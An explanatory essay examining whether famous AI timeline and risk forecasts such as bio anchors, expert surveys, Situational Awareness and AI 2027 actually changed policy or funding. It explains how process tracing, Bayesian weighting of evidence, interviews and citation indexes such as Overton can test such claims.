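# Testing whether AI timeline and risk forecasts shaped policy and research

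## The forecasts and what is claimed for them

A timeline forecast is a published estimate of when AI will reach some level of ability. A risk forecast is a published estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or a warning that it could. Most timeline forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Since 2020 a few forecasts of both kinds have become famous well outside the field, and both admirers and detractors say they changed what governments, AI companies and research funders did.

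In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that some of the best-known models are "shaping expectations about AI timelines across research, industry, and government". They also write that decision-makers "have historically underused forecasts". Both can be true, because people can change their expectations without changing their decisions.

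### The documents

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* ("bio anchors"), is about AI that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Such AI is a different target from AGI and would arguably arrive later.

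The method for forecasting such AI is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system on a par with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Scott Alexander's blog post *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, goes through the arithmetic. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) per second. Cotra assumes that engineered networks are about ten times less efficient, so a comparable network would need 10¹⁶. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a network of that size, so Cotra uses six estimates and weights them by plausibility.

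| Basis of the estimate | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network that gets feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network that gets feedback within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| What all nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| The human genome, treated as the thing to train | 10³³ | 10% |

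The missing tenth, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, covers the possibility that all six are too low.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a run of 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation halves every two and a half. Together these trends make the same run about ten times cheaper every four years. Cotra also assumes that spending on the largest run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years after that. The forecast date is when this budget covers the cost of the run. Cotra put the chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. When Alexander changed several of the assumptions at once, the median moved only to about 2065. That small shift offers limited reassurance, because the six estimates of the computation needed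 span seventeen orders of magnitude.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", asked readers not to spread the key graphs on social media, and said the conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". The strongest claim about the report's influence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had attacked its method years earlier and who treats it as close to an institutional view. In December 2025 he argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that long timelines of this kind had been "in control of funding". He meant this as an accusation, because he thinks the dates were far too late and that money went to the wrong work as a result. One respondent, who had worked at a research centre that the foundation funded, denied that the beliefs "made much of a difference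 to their grant making" on technical research.

Whether the forecast date was right does not settle that dispute, because a forecast's accuracy does not determine its influence. Cotra moved the median to about 2040 in 2022. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) called the report the "landmark" forecast of the early 2020s but said that its date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The third survey was answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). As Sarma and colleagues summarise them, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later,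 although the two questions sound much alike. Rewording a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. A speechwriter therefore has some freedom to choose which date to present as what AI researchers expect.

The surveys also include risk forecasts. Most participants gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance.

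Sarma and colleagues call the wider forecasting literature "highly influential" but contradict this by saying it is underused. Neither remark singles out the surveys. In the replies to Yudkowsky, a contributor gave a more concrete example, a 2017 report that Finland's foreign ministry produced with two Oxford research groups. It cites a 2014 expert survey with a median of 2040 for human-level AI. However, Nick Bostrom, who had co-run the survey, directed one of the two Oxford groups, so the citation doesn't show that the survey reached the government independently of the people who ran it.

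Leopold Aschenbrenner published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. The essay extrapolates the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency that carried language models from one generation to the next. On that basis, Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher, which is the essay's working definition of AGI. Such models would then speed up AI research and lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He argues that the American government has not noticed this and that falling behind China would be disastrous. The business magazine Fortune compared his aim to that of the diplomat George Kennan, who wrote the "Long Telegram" to alert Washington to the Soviet threat.

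Fortune also reported that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around "like the juiciest classified NSA assessment", and that its ideas "have rippled from Silicon Valley into Washington". An AI governance expert said in the same article that Aschenbrenner "took what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. That disputes the essay's originality rather than its influence, since an unoriginal essay can still bring an idea to readers who would never have met it. But if the idea was already on its way to Washington by other routes, the essay may have changed only how a decision was worded.

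*AI 2027* followed in April 2025, published by the non-profit AI Futures Project. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also worked at OpenAI. It presents a scenario roughly month by month, with supporting forecasts. In it, AI agents take over much of programming, then AI research itself, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Alexander, who co-wrote it, sums up the likely outcome as oligarchy or extinction.

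The title of *AI 2027* has caused confusion. A member of the team wrote in the replies to Yudkowsky that the scenario was "obviously not a confident prediction" of AGI in 2027, only a plausible course and roughly the most likely one. The most likely year can fall well before the median, the year by which the odds reach one half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, as around 2031. People who cite the scenario as a prediction for 2027 therefore overstate its forecast, even before they make any claim about its effects.

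Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that Vice President JD Vance had read the *AI 2027* scenario and that it "created waves among AI researchers and the media". By contrast, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years mostly out of sight, "not from splashy public communications". Muehlhauser's examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and the AI companies' own safety policies. Muehlhauser did not mention *AI 2027*, and acknowledged that writings on AI risk had influenced many of those people years before.

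The Axios story was about the group's next publication, a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. Alexander, who wrote parts of it, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as "a wish list" rather than another prediction. In the proposal's scenario, the United States and China agree to track AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The authors think inspectors could locate 98.5% of the chips. The two countries raise the permitted level of AI together, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most capable humans, and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe. Alexander explains how such a document might matter with an idea from Milton Friedman, that political change happens in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plan ready. Kokotajlo was less hopeful, telling Axios that it is worth recommending the right thing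 even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

### Four levels of influence

These claims differ in strength by a great deal, and a common scale makes them comparable. It has four levels.

- Exposure: a decision-maker read the forecast or had a briefing on it.
- Citation: a document or speech names or quotes the forecast.
- Stated reason: a decision-maker says that the forecast, or the belief it argues for, was a reason for a decision.
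- Changed decision: without the forecast, the decision would have been different.

Only a changed decision is a causal effect. The officials who passed round an essay, as reported by Fortune, and the Vice President's reading, as reported by Axios, are cases of exposure, and the Finnish report is a citation. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy with a colleague, gave a stated reason. He said in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* that the foundation was making "very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" on the hypothesis that this century could be the most important ever. Karnofsky was in a position to know why the foundation spent its money, but the reason he gave rests on a belief that a person can hold without having got it from Cotra's report. Yudkowsky's phrase "in control of funding" is a claim that a decision changed.

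Claims tend to climb this scale as people repeat them. In an invented example, a junior minister mentions at a dinner in March having read a forecast called *Machines by 2030*. In June the ministry doubles the budget of its AI testing office. A newsletter covering the budget calls the minister a reader of the forecast, and a podcast host then says the forecast "got the minister thinking". By the next spring, the forecast's funder lists the doubled budget among the results of its grant, while a hostile columnist complains that science fiction now sets public spending. All of them rely on one remark at a dinner, which proves only exposure. If civil servants had drafted the increase the autumn before the dinner, after a new chatbot embarrassed the national exam board, the forecast would have played no part in the increase. The funder and the columnist want opposite things, but the stronger claim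 suits them both, so neither has much reason to check it.

### Three uses of research

The scale measures how much someone has proved, so describing what a reader did with the document requires other terms. The standard ones come from Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how officials use social research. Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) separates several things people mean when they say that research was "used", and three of them matter here.

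Officials may use research to make a decision when a study supplies a fact they lack. They may use it to reframe a problem, as ideas from many studies gradually spread into general conversation and change what seems worth worrying about. Or they may use it to justify a position they already hold. Weiss thought that gradual reframing was probably the most common of these uses, and observed that officials influenced this way could rarely name the study responsible.

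Cotra's report came closest in design to the first kind, since a foundation with money to allocate had asked for it. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* aim at reframing. Muehlhauser's concession describes the same effect, years later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, fears that *Situational Awareness* will be put to the third use. He told Fortune that officials in Washington who already wanted to race China would pick up the essay, even if its author did not share their view.

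Citation counts are therefore an unreliable guide to how much a forecast affected decisions. People who use a forecast to justify a decision they have already made tend to cite it often, because they want to be seen quoting an authority. The forecast may have had no effect in such cases, though it can help the decision survive opposition. A forecast that changes how people frame an issue may alter many decisions and hardly be cited.

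### The confounding problem

The main difficulty is confounding, which even a perfect record of who read what would not remove. Confounding occurs when a third factor causes both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, making them appear linked. Here that factor is AI itself. A capability shock, meaning a sudden public advance such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, leads forecasters to bring their dates forward and ministers to call meetings. New policy then follows alarming forecasts even if no minister read them. The effects of forecasts and AI advances can be hard to separate even within weeks. While the Forecasting Research Institute was collecting answers for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the evaluation group METR added a new Anthropic model to the benchmark that participants were forecasting. In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's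 past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky tried to deal with the problem by setting a rule that only opinions from before ChatGPT counted as evidence about the foundation, because ChatGPT "moved the Overton window", the range of views that a person can voice without losing standing. The rule is sensible, but it also excludes *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and the 2023 survey, which all came later.

### Who needs the answer

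Yudkowsky complained that calling the forecast *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo replied that *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would, in hindsight, have been a better title, while another contributor thought no other title would have drawn as much attention. That attention justifies the loss of credibility only if it influences decisions. Influence also makes forecasts harder to score, since a warning that persuades governments to slow AI down will look like a failed prediction.

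If Muehlhauser is right, funders achieve more with a grant for quiet policy work than with one for a widely read scenario, and a funder who counts citations will choose the wrong projects. Sarma and colleagues want public agencies and philanthropies to invest in better forecasting, but they also give a reason why officials might not use it. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend forecasts that compare what happens under different choices.

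Critics carry the same burden of proof as the authors they criticise. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which provides much of AI safety's funding, told Fortune that colleagues resented Aschenbrenner for promoting a "race to AGI" that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". That is true only if someone in a government or company raced who would otherwise have held back. Evidence that officials enjoyed his essay is no better evidence of harm than of benefit.

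## How process tracing tests a claim of influence

A researcher who wants to know why a government adopted a strategy has one case to study and cannot rerun it without the suspected cause. Political scientists developed process tracing for this situation. The researcher sets out the chain of events by which the cause supposedly led to the decision, works out what traces each event should have left in files, drafts and memories, and looks for them. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story in which the suspects are the hypotheses and the clues are the evidence. Holmes starts with a known death, whereas a researcher who studies influence may find that there was none.

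### The steps of a claim

If a forecast changed a policy, at least five things happened. Someone published the forecast, an official read it or heard about it, the official came to believe something new, someone wrote that belief into a draft, and someone with authority adopted the draft. Each step should leave a trace, but most of these traces could also have other causes.

| Step | Trace to look for | What else could explain the trace |
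|---|---|---|
| Publication | A dated first version | Little, though the ideas may have circulated earlier |
| Reading | Briefing packs, forwarded emails, meeting records | Officials read many things that they then ignore |
| Change of belief | The official's statements before and after differ | A new AI model came out in the same months |
| Entry into a draft | Dates, phrases or mistakes from the forecast appear between one draft and the next | The drafters and the forecaster used the same source |
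| Adoption | Minutes or cover notes that defend the passage | An ally, a party or the press wanted the same measure |

Evidence that each step in a sequence happened does not by itself show that one step led to the next. In *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024) discuss a study by the political scientist Bakke of why local fighters in the Chechen wars turned to suicide attacks. Bakke showed that foreign fighters had set up training camps, that the camps taught more radical tactics and that local fighters' tactics changed afterwards. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo accept this sequence, but they would also want local fighters to confirm that the teaching had persuaded them. Similarly, evidence that an essay came out in June, a minister read it in July and a strategy followed in November would not by itself show that the essay influenced the strategy.

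Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, offers a partial remedy, which is to check the outcome for detailed features that the supposed link would have produced. If a strategy repeats an arithmetical error original to the essay, its drafters almost certainly took the figure from the essay or from someone who had. A shared worry about China is weaker evidence, because they could have picked it up anywhere.

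Methodologists disagree about how much of the chain a researcher has to document. Beach and Pedersen, in *Process-Tracing Methods*, want evidence that every part of it was present. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would accept strong evidence about one part, provided that it clearly favours the claim over its rivals. Both positions have merit for forecasts. A long chain is fragile. If each of the four steps after publication has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 41% chance. But evidence of a later step can also establish an earlier one. If a ministry draft reproduces a paragraph from a forecast, somebody there had read at least that paragraph, though this doesn't prove that anybody changed their mind. A change of belief needs separate evidence, and it is the step that leaves the fewest written records.

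### Four tests

Traces also differ in how much they can prove. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, first published in 1997, introduced four tests that the field still uses. Collier and Andrew Bennett, a political scientist at Georgetown University, later sorted the tests by whether passing is necessary for a claim to survive and whether passing is sufficient to establish it.

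| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Example: did an essay change a ministry's AI strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The strategy gives the same date for AGI as the essay |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The essay came out before the ministry decided |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | A memo from before the first draft proposes the policy and gives the essay as the reason |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | In a complete file of drafts and minutes, the policy appears only after the essay, and the essay is the only argument for it |

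Failing a hoop test rules a claim out, but passing one does not confirm it. Finding a smoking gun more or less confirms a claim, even though the lack of one weakens it only somewhat. A straw in the wind makes a claim slightly more or less likely, though several together can count for a lot. Single doubly decisive tests are rare in social science, so researchers usually have to build one by combining weaker tests.

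The easiest hoop test is to check the order of events. In the earlier example of the minister's dinner, this test rules out the forecast as a cause of the budget increase if civil servants had drafted the increase the autumn before.

Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a racehorse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife on him. How strongly the knife supports the theory that he meant to injure the horse depends on the reader's background knowledge. If it is extraordinary for a trainer to carry such a knife, it is a smoking gun, but if it is only somewhat odd, it is a straw in the wind. Holmes then clears the two human suspects and concludes, mostly from straws in the wind, that the horse kicked the trainer to death. Elimination works here because there are few suspects. But a ministry forming its AI policy hears from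 so many people that nobody can be confident of having listed every influence, so ruling some out provides much less support for the rest.

### The same reasoning in numbers

Bennett's *Process Tracing with Bayes* (2014) moves beyond necessity and sufficiency to probability. Fairfield, a political scientist, and Charman, a physicist, go further and consider the four categories dispensable, because evidence differs in degree and not in type. They rely on Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

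posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however well it fits the claim.

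In an invented example, a ministry writes in its AI strategy that AGI could arrive by 2030 and sets up a testing programme to prepare for it. An essay with the same AGI date had come out ten months earlier. The claim is that the ministry would not have set up the programme without the essay. The rival explanation is that it would have done so anyway, because a startling new chatbot had just appeared. The chatbot is an obvious reason to act, so the researcher starts by giving the claim a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

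If the essay influenced the ministry, the probability that the strategy would give the same date, 2030, is, say, 0.8. Without any influence, the probability is still 0.4, because 2030 is a round number that many forecasts mention. The researcher then searches the files for a memo that quotes the essay and predates the first draft. Officials settle many things in conversation, so the probability of such a memo is only 0.3 even if the essay influenced the ministry. If it didn't, the probability is 0.02.

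| Evidence | If influenced | If not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Strategy gives the essay's date | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Then: the memo turns up | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Or: a full search finds no memo | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 10 to 21 | 32% |

The last two rows show the asymmetry of a smoking-gun test. Finding the memo raises the probability of influence by 51 points, but not finding it lowers the probability by only 8, because most essays that had influence would not have left such a memo.

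The researcher has already counted the date as a clue, so the probabilities for the memo have to take it into account. If the drafters took the date from the memo, the two clues partly duplicate each other. Fairfield and Charman insist on this step but admit that it is hard to do well, because clues can depend on each other in several ways at once.

The result depends on the starting odds. A reader who starts from even odds ends at 97% after both clues, and one who starts from 1 to 20 ends at 60%. The figure of 0.02 deserves more suspicion than the starting odds do. It is right only if officials hardly ever quote an essay that makes no difference to them, which is surely wrong for a famous essay. The more famous a forecast is, the less a quotation from it proves. If the essay is circulating widely in the capital, the probability that a memo quotes it might be 0.15 in a ministry that would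 have acted anyway. The likelihood ratio then drops from 15 to 2, and the memo raises the probability of the claim from 40% to 57% instead of 91%.

Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, the unit engineers use for sound. The number of decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive, and point out that Bennett's example of a smoking gun, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, comes to only 6. The matching date provides 3 decibels, and the memo provides 12 at the original, generous figure.

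None of these numbers is measured, and Fairfield and Charman say that assigning them is partly arbitrary. Their full written analysis of one case was longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys told Bennett that researchers had to be making these judgements anyway, a remark Bennett repeats in *A Seminal Achievement* (2022). Assigning numbers is most useful when two people disagree, because they can see where they disagree. For example, two people who argue over whether an essay changed a policy may agree about every document and differ only on how often officials quote things that didn't influence them.

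### Which rival?

"Not influenced" covers several different explanations, and Fairfield and Charman advise against testing a claim against its bare negation. In their example, police find murder suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. In the ministry's case, the rival explanation is that the minister had already decided and wanted an authority to quote. The strategy would then repeat the essay's date, and officials would write memos about the essay, just as if it had persuaded them. Only the timing of a memo helps to separate the two explanations, and not completely, since a minister can decide well before anyone drafts anything.

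Fairfield and Charman's real example is a Chilean reform of 2005, which abolished a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield's explanation is that the president publicly challenged the right-wing opposition to support the reform during an election campaign in which inequality had become a major issue. One rival explanation is that Chile's consensual political institutions made the reform possible. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by then, because the assets that qualified for the subsidy had declined. Government insiders told Fairfield that their coalition had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before and had always given up because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this very strong evidence against the institutional explanation (30 decibels), since the institutions had been the same on those earlier occasions, but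 only weak evidence against the declining-assets explanation (3 decibels).

Rival explanations can also be true together. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends a scheme by Sherry Zaks in which mutually exclusive explanations are only one of four kinds. Fairfield and Charman deal with mixtures by splitting them into separate hypotheses, such as "both, but mostly the chatbot" and "both, but mostly the essay". If the chatbot alarmed the minister, the idea for the programme came from the essay, and neither would have been enough alone, then each changed the decision. If the chatbot alone would have led to the same programme, the essay changed at most the strategy's explanation of it.

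### When the trace is missing

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) reviews how researchers have tried to measure lobbyists' influence and warns that process tracing can underestimate it. Researchers who find a gap in the chain of evidence may conclude that there was no influence, when the relevant meeting took place in private.

The fall from 40% to 32% in the ministry case depended on a full search that would have found any memo. If most of the files were secret and the search had only a one-in-ten chance of finding an existing memo, finding nothing would lower 40% only to about 39%. Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, recommend looking first at how the records came about, especially how the people involved decided whether to leave traces of their actions and motives. Officials who work on national security,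 or who expect a freedom-of-information request, have good reasons not to leave any. Missing evidence matters much more where people routinely leave records. If a ministry lists every outside source for its strategy and the essay isn't on the list, the claim that the essay influenced the strategy comes close to failing a hoop test.

### Asking the people who were there

When documents are missing, researchers use elite interviews, which are interviews with people who took part in a decision or watched it closely. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo found 183 process-tracing articles published in five leading journals between 2013 and 2023, and 114 of them used interviews.

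Six people may have made the decision, and interviewing a hundred others will not make up for missing them. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, therefore argues for choosing interviewees deliberately instead of at random. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo agree, and object to a warning from the sociology journal *Gender & Society* that it will closely scrutinize interview-based papers with fewer than 35 interviewees. They would look first for people who were directly involved and then for those close to them, and they prefer people who were around at the time to those who arrived well afterwards. Senior officials can still be poor witnesses to a decision. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, for example, learned that his government had put missiles in Cuba only after the Americans had found them.

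Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo also advise interviewing people in the order of the supposed chain of influence. For the ministry, that means interviewing the adviser who passed the essay around, then the drafter, then the minister. The interviewer can use each conversation to decide what to ask in the next one, and can more easily notice when somebody leaves something out.

Interviewees can mislead researchers, often without meaning to. Dür notes that people interpret the past using what they know now and turn unconnected events into a story. An official who skimmed an essay and later saw it become famous may sincerely remember it as a turning point. Notes and emails from the time are the best check on such memories.

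Lobbyists tend to claim that they had an impact, and decision-makers tend to claim that they acted free of outside influence. A forecast's author and funder have reason to exaggerate its influence, while a minister may deny it to sound independent or claim it to sound well read. Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence as "this person said X", not as X itself, and then consider how likely the person would be to say it under each hypothesis. An author is about equally likely to claim to have influenced a minister whether or not it is true, so the claim is almost no evidence of influence. An admission against the speaker's own interest is much stronger evidence. In research on human rights trials in Latin America, Gonzalez-Ocantos interviewed judges who admitted that they had known little international law and had learned it informally from campaign groups, some of which were parties to their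 cases. The equivalent in the ministry would be a drafter who admits copying the date from an essay without checking it.

Interviewees may also want to please, so an official who knows that the researcher is writing about the essay will tend to include it in their account. It helps to begin with an open question about an early stage, without mentioning the theory. Gonzalez-Ocantos first asked one judge how he had thought about human rights cases in the 1990s, and the judge brought up the campaign groups' lessons unprompted. In the ministry, the researcher would ask how people there came to think about AI that year and see whether anyone mentioned the essay. If nobody did, that would also be informative, but only to a limited extent.

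If interviewees don't mention a rival explanation, that also proves little unless they were asked about it. When Masullo studied why Colombian villages refused to cooperate with armed groups, villagers in the first round of interviews mentioned no single event that had set off the refusal. He had not asked about such events, so he went back and did, and only then treated the villagers' answers as evidence against that explanation. Similarly, if a researcher asks only about the essay, interviewees' silence about the chatbot is little evidence that it had no influence.

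Cross-checking is hard because sources that agree may not be independent. Three officials who tell the same story count as one piece of evidence if they got it from the same newspaper article or from each other. Fairfield and Charman therefore count similar statements by Chile's former president and a finance ministry official as a single clue. Researchers usually stop interviewing one kind of person once further interviews add nothing new. This is sensible as long as they remember that the repetition may reflect a shared source. Dür adds that the people who are easiest to reach often have a stake in how others see the event.

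### Two alternatives from research on lobbying

Process tracing is slow, and Dür compares it with two methods that can cover more cases. The first is attributed influence, in which researchers ask groups about their own influence or each other's, or ask outside experts. This is relatively simple and can detect channels that leave no written record, but it measures reputation. In European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the campaign groups. Experts may be repeating what they have read, or the common belief that big companies are powerful. A survey that asked AI policy experts which forecasts had mattered would mostly measure which ones were famous. The same weakness affects press reports that everyone in a capital has read an essay.

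Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each side wanted, ignoring what people say about influence. Schneider and Baltz applied it to 15 European Commission proposals, measuring how much closer a national government's position moved to what a group wanted between the lead ministry's first position and the final one. In the invented ministry, suppose the essay's author wanted 100 million a year for testing, the ministry first planned 20 million, and it ended at 60 million. The gap shrank from 80 to 40, so the author scores 40. The method works even if everything happened in secret, but the author would also score 40 if the chatbot had caused the whole increase.

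Comparing outcomes with an author's preferences can also miss influence. If the finance ministry had wanted to cut the 20 million to nothing and the essay prevented that, the amount would not have changed and the author would score zero. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether they account for the reversion point, the policy that would apply if nobody made a new decision. The method can also underrate people who make extreme demands. A related method, applied to the 1992 climate convention, gave the United States much less influence than the European Union or Japan. Dür suspects that this is because it scores parties on how close they were to the final text, not on how far they moved it. An author who demands a halt to AI development and gets a reporting rule would score badly, even if the rule exists only because of the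 demand. A timeline forecast that gives a date and recommends nothing can't be scored this way, because it has no preferred outcome to compare with the actual one.

Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and suggests combining methods so that the errors offset each other. One procedure he mentions compares actors' views of their own influence with the views of other key players and the researcher's own process tracing. He has no general answer for what to do when the methods disagree. With AI forecasts, the methods can also agree and both be wrong. A striking new AI model can make the forecasts famous, so that people credit them with more influence, and can also push governments towards the policies the forecasters wanted, which raises their preference attainment. Both methods could then indicate that an essay had a large influence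 when it changed nothing. To detect this error, the researcher would need to find a similar ministry that saw the same model but never saw the essay.

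## What citation counts can and cannot show

Process tracing can take months for a single decision. Counting citations is much quicker, since software can search millions of policy documents for a forecast, and it gives funders a number they can compare across grants. At best, that number measures citation, the second of the four levels of influence. It is a poor measure even of that for AI forecasts, because the software works best on journal articles, which most of the famous forecasts are not.

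### How Overton counts

Many researchers who count policy citations use Overton, an index that opened in 2019 and that its makers call the largest of its kind. It defines a policy document broadly, as anything written mainly for or by policymakers and published by a policy-focused organisation, including think tanks and campaign groups as well as governments. The software scans each document for text that looks like a reference, picks out the title, source and year, and searches for a match in Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers assign to academic work. It finds citations of other policy documents by comparing the same text with Overton's own index. Overton's makers would rather miss a reference than record a false one, so the counts tend to be too low.

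Few academic publications are cited in policy documents. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) looked for citations to 18.3 million publications from 2010–2019 in the policy documents that Overton had indexed by June 2020. Only 3.9% of the publications had been cited. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities but 0.93% in mathematics and computer science, so a single policy citation puts a computer science paper in the top 1% of its field by this measure. Older publications were more likely to have been cited. About 6.5% of those from 2010 had a policy citation, against 0.8% of those from 2019, so a forecast about 2027 may be out of date before policy documents cite it.

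Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, started with the 17.5 million policy documents in Overton in June 2025. They found references to academic research in 7.7% of them and to other policy documents in 10.6%. The rates differ greatly by publisher. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research | Share of all research-citing documents |
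|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% | about 52% |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 8.0% | 20.9% | about 22% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% | about 24% |
| Others, such as open repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% | about 3% |

Think tanks publish one in seventeen of the documents but about one in four of those that cite research. If a forecaster reports forty policy citations, many may come from think tanks, including some where the forecaster's friends work. Overton lets users restrict a search to government documents, and anyone who quotes a total should say whether they did.

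Murat and colleagues also warn about coverage. The United States accounts for 40% of the documents, and English-language documents contain 83% of the detected references to research. The software often misses references in Chinese and Japanese documents, so a low count in those languages is weak evidence about what officials read. AI regulation falls partly under law and partly under politics, and documents on those subjects rarely cite research and more often cite other policy documents.

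### Why AI forecasts escape the count

Fang and colleagues could match only publications with a DOI. Ajeya Cotra circulated the biological anchors report as a draft, and *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* came out on their own websites. Overton can still find a web report if it indexes the publisher as a policy source, but it is unlikely to index a personal website. The AI Impacts survey is an exception because it appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. By then it had been public for more than a year, and the software may not connect citations of the earlier version with the journal article. Neither of the Leiden studies counts citations of AI forecasts separately.

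Officials also use work without citing it. Murat and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the low citation rate in government documents, alongside technical failures and a lack of interest in evidence. They recommend interviews to find out which it is.

The *2025 impact report* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists briefings for members of the US Congress, congressional staff and the British government's AI directorate, as well as paid consultations with the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. None of these would add to a citation count unless a later document named Epoch. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center told Epoch that a report on Germany's computing strategy had relied heavily on its data and had informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Overton might record the report's citation of Epoch, but not the conversations.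 Luke Muehlhauser wrote that a timelines analysis for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking often took its numbers from Epoch, but this use of research by a major funder would probably never appear in a policy document.

These statements deserve some skepticism because Epoch collected them for a survey of its own impact and published them while raising money, and Coefficient Giving had funded Epoch. They are still better evidence of use than the report's headline count of 107 "notable mentions in media & reports". The published selection from those mentions includes a Federal Reserve research note, an article in the *Financial Times* and a supporting forecast for *AI 2027*. An economist at the central bank might learn something new from the note, but the *AI 2027* mention is one group of forecasters citing another.

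### What a citation proves

A citation shows that somebody who worked on a document knew of the forecast, or of another text that quoted it, but that person may not have read past the summary. To learn more, a researcher has to look at what the citation is for.

Overton counts all citations alike, whatever their purpose. Some supply a fact that the argument needs. Others are ceremonial and only lend authority to a decision already made. Citations can also be critical, as when an official cites *AI 2027* to explain why the ministry is not planning for superintelligence. A critical citation may be better evidence of attention than a ceremonial one, since people seldom rebut something that nobody around them takes seriously.

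The purpose of a citation can vary widely, as three publications from official bodies show. The Finnish foreign ministry's 2017 report cites an expert survey. The European Commission cites Epoch in its questions and answers on general-purpose AI. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts that uses Epoch's data throughout.

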